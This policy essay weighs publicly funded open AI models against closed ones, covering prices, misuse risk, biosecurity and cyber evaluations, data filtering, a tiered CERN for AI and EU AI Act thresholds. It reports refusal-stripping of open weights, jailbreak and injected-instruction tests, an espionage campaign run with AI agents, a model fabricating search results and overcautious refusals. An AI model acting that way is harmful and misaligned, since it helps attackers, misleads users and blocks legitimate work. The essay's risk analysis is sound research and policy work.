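Ownership of computing power is the most concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of 500 machines, and China had 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's machines, but Abecassis and colleagues' figures for the G7 show a similar pattern. Releasing a free model doesn't change who owns the computing power. It may even increase demand for Nvidia's chips, which would explain why Nvidia publishes models. A shared public computing centre would give governments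 a slightly larger share of the total, but they would still buy the chips from Nvidia.

A fully open project can help newcomers by publishing the text it has collected and cleaned. Someone starting a language model in 2026 can save months of work by using the datasets behind OLMo and Apertus. But plenty of web text was available anyway. Records of what users asked, corrected and accepted are scarcer, and downloading a model's weights doesn't provide them.

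Free weights have their greatest effect on the market for models themselves, where they limit what a closed company can charge. Suppose a closed model is worth *v* to a customer, the best free model is worth *w*, and running the free one costs *c*. The customer will pay the closed company at most

*c* + (*v* − *w*).

If a customer values the closed model at $100 a month and the free one at $80, and running the free one costs $5, the company can charge at most $25. Without any alternative, it could charge up to $100.

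Only the best free model affects the price in this formula. A public model worth $50 to the same customer would not lower the price, because the customer would already prefer the free one worth $80. For English-language programming, Kimi and GLM now limit prices in the way supporters of public AI wanted a public model to. A public model can still set the limit where company models are poor, as Apertus may do for translation into Romansh, or where a buyer must know the training data. It would also do so everywhere else if the companies stopped publishing open models for long enough.

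Some evidence suggests that openly released weights hold prices down. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds a year. Better chips and methods explain part of that fall, and nobody has separated their effect from that of competition. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of output on its own service by 2.3 to 4.6 times, but other hosts can run its published weights and charge less.

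The revenue of closed companies suggests that this restraint has limits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They also think hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, so strong free competition is recent and customers may not have had time to respond. Still, businesses have been paying enormous sums for models a few months ahead of the free ones, either because that lead is worth a great deal to them or because they are paying for something other than the weights.

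### Products, clouds and who profits

People who pay for closed models are probably paying largely for the product built around the model. Most people who use ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot, have never chosen a model by comparing weights. Tan and colleagues expect closed models to spread even further as Google and Microsoft build them into search and office software. A rival that builds its product on a free model still has to find users.

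Developers are more willing to switch. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests through OpenRouter for 51 weeks in a row. OpenRouter is an unusual market, however, because people use it so that they can move between models, and large firms often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company. Even this route to open models is privately owned, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it that same month.

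In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about their difficulties with open models, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 26% security or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of running them. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, which makes its unfavourable findings about open models easier to believe. The survey suggests that funding hosting, security and support would help more developers than funding another model.

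Another objection is that large companies profit from open work as much as anyone. Tan and colleagues, who favour public funding, concede most of this. Closed laboratories can use the tests, datasets and training methods that open projects publish while keeping their own secret, and companies like Meta would gain if the public paid for inference. A licence that lets everyone use a model also lets large companies such as Google use it.

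The effect of open models on concentration depends on who gains most from them. A start-up that gets a good free model has something it could never have afforded to build, while Google gains very little because it already has a better one. Publishing weights therefore helps small companies relative to large ones. It is less clear that publishing research methods does the same, since a company with hundreds of thousands of chips can make more use of a new training method than a university can. A public laboratory could charge its richest users, as Meta does, but its models would then no longer be open source in the strict sense.

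Public buyers may also pay the same companies for computing. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025. All three now offer Muse Spark Open on their platforms. A ministry that runs an open model on machines rented from Amazon depends less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but just as much on American technology.

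An organisation using an open model can at least move it elsewhere, and the alternatives for small offices are improving. Meta ran Muse Spark Open on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers with 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them. The model takes up 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The computer has to read the 42 billion active weights for each token, which takes 0.035 seconds at 1.2 terabytes a second. If the machines took turns, one user would get at most about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a person reading the answer, but a ministry with thousands of staff would still need a data centre.

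## Misuse of openly released models, and proposals to restrict the strongest ones

If a small office can run Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers, a fraud ring can too, and Meta would have no way of noticing. Such undetected misuse is the most serious objection to making open release the purpose of a CERN for AI. The objection is weak for a translation model two years behind the frontier, but it grows stronger as governments spend more on improving their models.

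### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking conversations with separate software, closing the accounts of people who get past both, and, as a last resort, switching the model off. Once the company publishes the weights, only the trained refusals still apply to copies that other people run, and those people can remove them.

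The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions that people have deliberately stripped of their safety training. Removing refusals takes little skill or money, because post-training mostly changes how a model behaves and leaves in place what it learned before. The Centre also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to ordinary tasks, and standard tests failed to detect the change.

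Refusals in an open model mostly stop casual misuse, because a determined criminal could train the model not to refuse. They also get in the way of honest users. Apertus 1.5, for instance, refuses many requests that only sound dangerous, and a clerk using it in a cantonal office would have to put up with that.

Closed models get misused too. Anthropic discovered a large espionage campaign in which attackers had used agents running on Claude, its closed model, to break into major organisations. But Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. If the attackers had used a downloaded model instead, their victims would have had to detect the attacks themselves. Licences are a weak substitute for this monitoring. Meta's licence forbade military use of Llama, but Chinese researchers allegedly adapted it for military purposes.

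### Marginal risk

None of this shows how much harm a particular release would do, because criminals already have search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other free models. What matters is marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. If *n* groups attempt some kind of attack each year, a share *p* of them succeed, and each success does damage *h*, then

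marginal risk = *h* × (*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀),

where 1 stands for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it.

Suppose 1,000 groups attempt an attack each year and 2% succeed. A new model is released that raises the success rate to 3% and leads another 100 groups to try. Successful attacks then rise from 20 to 33, so the release causes 13 of them. If an equally capable model had already been free to download, all 33 would have happened without the release.

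Apertus is roughly in this position. Anyone who wants to misuse a free model can use Kimi or GLM, which are far more capable, so withdrawing Apertus would protect almost nobody. Withdrawing a public model could protect many more people if it were better than every other free model.

This measure lets developers choose a flattering baseline. If each new release makes attacks only 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after twelve releases the success rate has more than tripled (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). A public laboratory should also compare its models with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do without any AI model.

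### Biology: a laboratory trial and a worst-case test

Many of the worst fears concern biological weapons. The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 novices attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled a virology procedure. Half could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet.

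AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core of the procedure. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With so few finishers, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

The results for single tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, though the data are compatible with no benefit or with a doubling of the chance of success.

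The novices used the leading models of mid-2025. Apertus is weaker than those, so the trial is reassuring about Apertus. It is much less informative about the best free models of December 2026, which are far more capable than any the novices used.

Before OpenAI released its two open models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained that model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing for biology and practice on security challenges for hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the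 frontier.

This is the right kind of test because it assumes that somebody will remove the model's refusals. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and part of its case rested on a comparison with open models already in circulation, a baseline that gradually rises. A public laboratory could run the same test with outside experts and publish the result. It would need people who know how to make a model dangerous, and few university teams employ any.

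### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer who can't rely on refusals can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. One filter searched for telltale terms, and a second, more careful one assessed the documents the first had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

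The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, they resisted learning the material more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods.

That is the most encouraging result so far for people who want open models to be both good and safe, but it has gaps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. And 300 million tokens is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions used in pretraining, so a group with more text could train the model further. But good text of this kind is scarce, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests that governments may find it easier to protect specialised datasets in fields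 like biosecurity than to control the spread of models.

Filtering pretraining data suits public laboratories well. Apertus's builders already remove toxic text and content whose owners have opted out, so another filter would be a small addition. They would have to design it carefully, because a crude biosecurity filter could make Apertus a poor base for medical models. Fan and colleagues found that leaving out big publishers made their own models worse at biomedicine. A fully open project also has to decide what to publish about the filter. Releasing the filtered data carries little risk, but a list of everything removed would help people who want to do harm find dangerous material.

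Filtering is much less promising for cybersecurity. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of the skill it needs to exploit one, and no developer can remove that skill without making the model bad at programming.

### Cybersecurity on both sides

Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that open models like Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals can exploit the same capabilities. Apertus is currently a poor choice for both defenders and criminals because it is weak at programming.

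Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, three of them aimed at Swiss critical infrastructure, according to Ticinonews' *Ciberattacchi, da Berna nuovi strumenti di difesa* (2026). Two attacks succeeded but caused no serious disruption. The office expects more, because AI lets attackers find weaknesses faster and leaves companies less time to react. The count covers agents of every kind, so it isn't evidence against open models in particular. It is probably too low, since a victim can't easily tell whether a person or a program broke in.

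The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by the EU's cybersecurity agency that more than 80% of phishing campaigns against the EU use AI-generated content. Almost any model from the past three years can write a convincing email, so releasing one more would add next to nothing to this threat. Releasing one of the best models would matter more for finding unknown software flaws, because the best models can do things there that others can't. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) already raised concerns about DeepSeek-R1, which had shown offensive skills in OCCULT, an evaluation by the American research organisation MITRE. By the end of 2026, R1 was nearly two years old and much stronger models were available for free.

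Government testers have concentrated on Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that had nothing to do with the user's task. CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, but the differences are large. The difference in refusals matters less than it seems to, because people can strip the refusals from any open model. But an agent that obeys malicious instructions is a danger to the people who use it, and a ministry choosing a free model should take that risk seriously.

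In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, a longer lag than most private estimates for open models. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that safeguards on closed models are improving. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported that it got past the defences of every system it tested, but that one system took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Open models can't benefit from most of that progress, because the better defences depend on the company running the model itself.

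### If a public model reached the frontier

Openness also has security benefits. Outsiders can look for faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose, as OnPrem.ai did when it found that Apertus had fabricated search results. A hospital or power company can run an open model on its own machines to analyse an attack, without sending sensitive security data to a foreign provider. As long as public models are less capable than the free models from companies, releasing them adds very little risk.

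The last of these arguments would fail if a public project reached the frontier, which EUROPA is unlikely to do. Attackers would then have a free model better than any other. The added risk would still be limited, because the best free company models are only three to seven months behind the closed frontier. If companies kept publishing at that pace, the public release would give attackers the same abilities only that much sooner.

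How much damage that does depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the time. Attackers probably would at first, because they need only one flaw and can use it the day they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and get thousands of organisations to install it. Many of those organisations are slow to adopt AI. The Centre for Future Generations puts adoption at 55% among European enterprises and 17% among small and medium-sized ones.

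A public laboratory could reduce the problem by letting software makers, hospitals and network operators use a new model for six months before publishing the weights. The Apertus team did this on a small scale with its early testers, although it was looking for faults in the model. A migration office that translates residence permits would lose little by waiting half a year. A delay doesn't help against dangers that nobody can patch, such as advice on biological weapons, so a model that gave real help of that kind would have to stay restricted.

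The best argument for public models is that they insure against companies ending their free releases. Their public benefit would be greatest in that situation, but so would the marginal risk of misuse. A strong public model would be the only one of its kind, and with no company about to publish an equally good one, it would give attackers far more than a few months' head start.

### The Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI

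The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) avoids this conflict by not promising to make everything open. Its proposal, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for a European CERN for AI, and it develops the graded security that LAION had only sketched. *CERN for AI* proposes a public institute that would pursue several lines of research into trustworthy AI and divide its work into two tiers. Its security levels come from the American think tank RAND, which rates defences by the attackers they can probably stop.

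| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop | Rough budget of such attackers | Tier in CFG's design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Lower |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Lower |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Upper |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | $10 million | Upper |
| 5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations | $1 billion | Perhaps later |

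Most research would belong to the lower tier, where the institute could share it with universities and companies. The upper tier would contain models whose capabilities passed a danger threshold, some defensive programmes, and a unit to analyse threats from AI and warn governments. Staff there would face integrity tests, and only a few could access the weights.

The security proposed for the upper tier looks too weak for the models it would hold. A frontier model that cost billions of euros would be a natural target for a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service, and level 4 isn't meant to stop those. Juijn and colleagues accept that the institute might later need level 5. Until then, a hostile state might obtain a model that European taxpayers had paid for but could not download.

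The follow-up report concentrates on access. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, adapted a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI under which the institute would become less open as its models became more dangerous:

1. It would publish the weights of its early models, so that small firms could build on them.
2. When a model posed too grave a risk for that, it would license the weights to qualified firms, which would help fund the research in return.
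3. When a model raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and sell access to a service that it ran itself.

This answers what happens to a model that fails its safety tests, which LAION left open. Somebody still has to set the thresholds. Petropoulos and colleagues would give ultimate control to the member countries, through a board of their representatives advised by two expert boards. The first members would be EU and associated countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. This arrangement provides considerably more public accountability than EUROPA has.

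### What it would cost and how it would earn money

The estimate of €30–35 billion for the first three years comes from Juijn and colleagues, whose own total is €31.5 billion.

| Item | Cost (€ billion) | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 13 | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | 6.5 | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Connections between chips | 5 | A mark-up on the price of the chips |
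| Staff | 4.5 | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | 1.5 | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | 1 | Maintenance and administration |

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion, but correcting it would hardly change the total. Staff would cost €1.5 billion a year, forty times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget, because the institute would have to compete with American companies for researchers.

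The budget also covers only three years. Running costs would continue at about €2.3 billion a year, and replacing the chips and their connections every five years would add €3.6 billion a year. The institute would therefore need roughly €6 billion a year to stay the same size, and more to keep up with growing companies.

CFG hopes much of this would come from customers. Juijn and colleagues suggest charging for licences and for access to closed models. They propose sharing the proceeds among members through shareholdings that would favour smaller countries while still rewarding larger investments. CFG also mentions dividends for participating countries and companies. If the research failed, the institute could rent out its chips. Six billion euros a year is a small fraction of what Anthropic earns, but customers would pay that much only for models about as good as Claude.

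The institute would earn most from the models it kept closed. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that hosted access might bring in more than the research costs. The members, who would have the final say on whether to publish a model, would then have a financial reason to find it too dangerous. An independent body with no share in the revenue should make that decision and publish its reasons.

### What the public would lose

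At the third stage, the institute would be selling a closed model owned by governments. The model could still pass the Public AI Network's test of public access if the institute charged no more than cost, but a policy of paying dividends makes that unlikely. Outside researchers could no longer study the weights. Ticino's migration office would need a licence to run the model on its own machines, and countries outside the partnership would be ordinary customers.

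Some of these losses are avoidable. CFG's later submission on open models recommends letting vetted researchers either download restricted models, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data, or examine them in an isolated environment without receiving the weights. That would preserve much of the outside scrutiny, but it wouldn't help a start-up or a small town that wanted the model for its own purposes.

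Restricting a public model also achieves little while equally capable ones are freely available. CFG complains that no shared standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a European institute restricted a model no better than Kimi, Europeans would lose access to it, while criminals could simply use Kimi. Restrictions would make sense only for abilities that freely available models didn't yet have, and the institute would need to review them every few months as those models improved.

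CFG's own reasoning supports a smaller role for new models. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues wrote that if companies released open models that competed at the very frontier, the institute should mostly build on those and study their safety, because training its own would duplicate work. This has nearly happened. They also described a scenario in which models became dangerous enough to justify restrictions, and a third that mixed the first two. The mixed scenario seems to describe the end of 2026 best, at least for cybersecurity. It leaves the institute with plenty to do, but it weakens the case for buying 200,000 superchips at the start.

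### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act already treats the strongest open models differently from the rest. It covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including public bodies and foreign developers. These providers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

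Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, for which Apertus 1.5 received its C grades. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model doesn't qualify as open source if its licence forbids commercial use or makes users above a certain size get separate permission. The exemption would therefore probably not cover Muse Spark Open, which has a $20 million revenue limit, or a CERN for AI that charged for licences to its open releases, as Juijn and colleagues propose.

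The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

The threshold is within reach of public projects. Apertus 1.0 took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extra 2 trillion tokens for version 1.5 brought the larger model to about 7.1 × 10²⁴. A model of the same size would cross the line at

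10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 24 trillion tokens.

Reaching the threshold would take about 13 million GPU-hours, worth perhaps $26–38 million, at the average speed of Apertus's accelerators. Version 2.0 could well reach it. EUROPA would just about reach it if it spent its whole EuroHPC grant on one run.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, however. A public team with mediocre methods might exceed the threshold with a model that adds no risk beyond that of Kimi, which is already free, while a very efficient company might build a better model and stay below it. DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest open models of its time, used only a third of the threshold amount. The presumption is still useful because a developer can calculate a model's training computing before training starts, but not its capabilities. The regulator's power to designate models and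 the developer's right to object should correct some mistakes.

A public laboratory above the threshold would have to test its model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the Apertus team, €15 million would be more than half the value of the computing used for version 1.0.

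The Act doesn't forbid such a laboratory to publish its weights, but some of its duties fit open models badly. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until they are released. Incidents are difficult to report when the developer can't see who is running the model, and a correction reaches only users who choose to install it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* finds significant gaps of this sort in both the Act and its code of practice. Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before release, through tests that assume someone will remove the model's refusals. A public laboratory should set aside money and computing time for these tests when it plans the training run.
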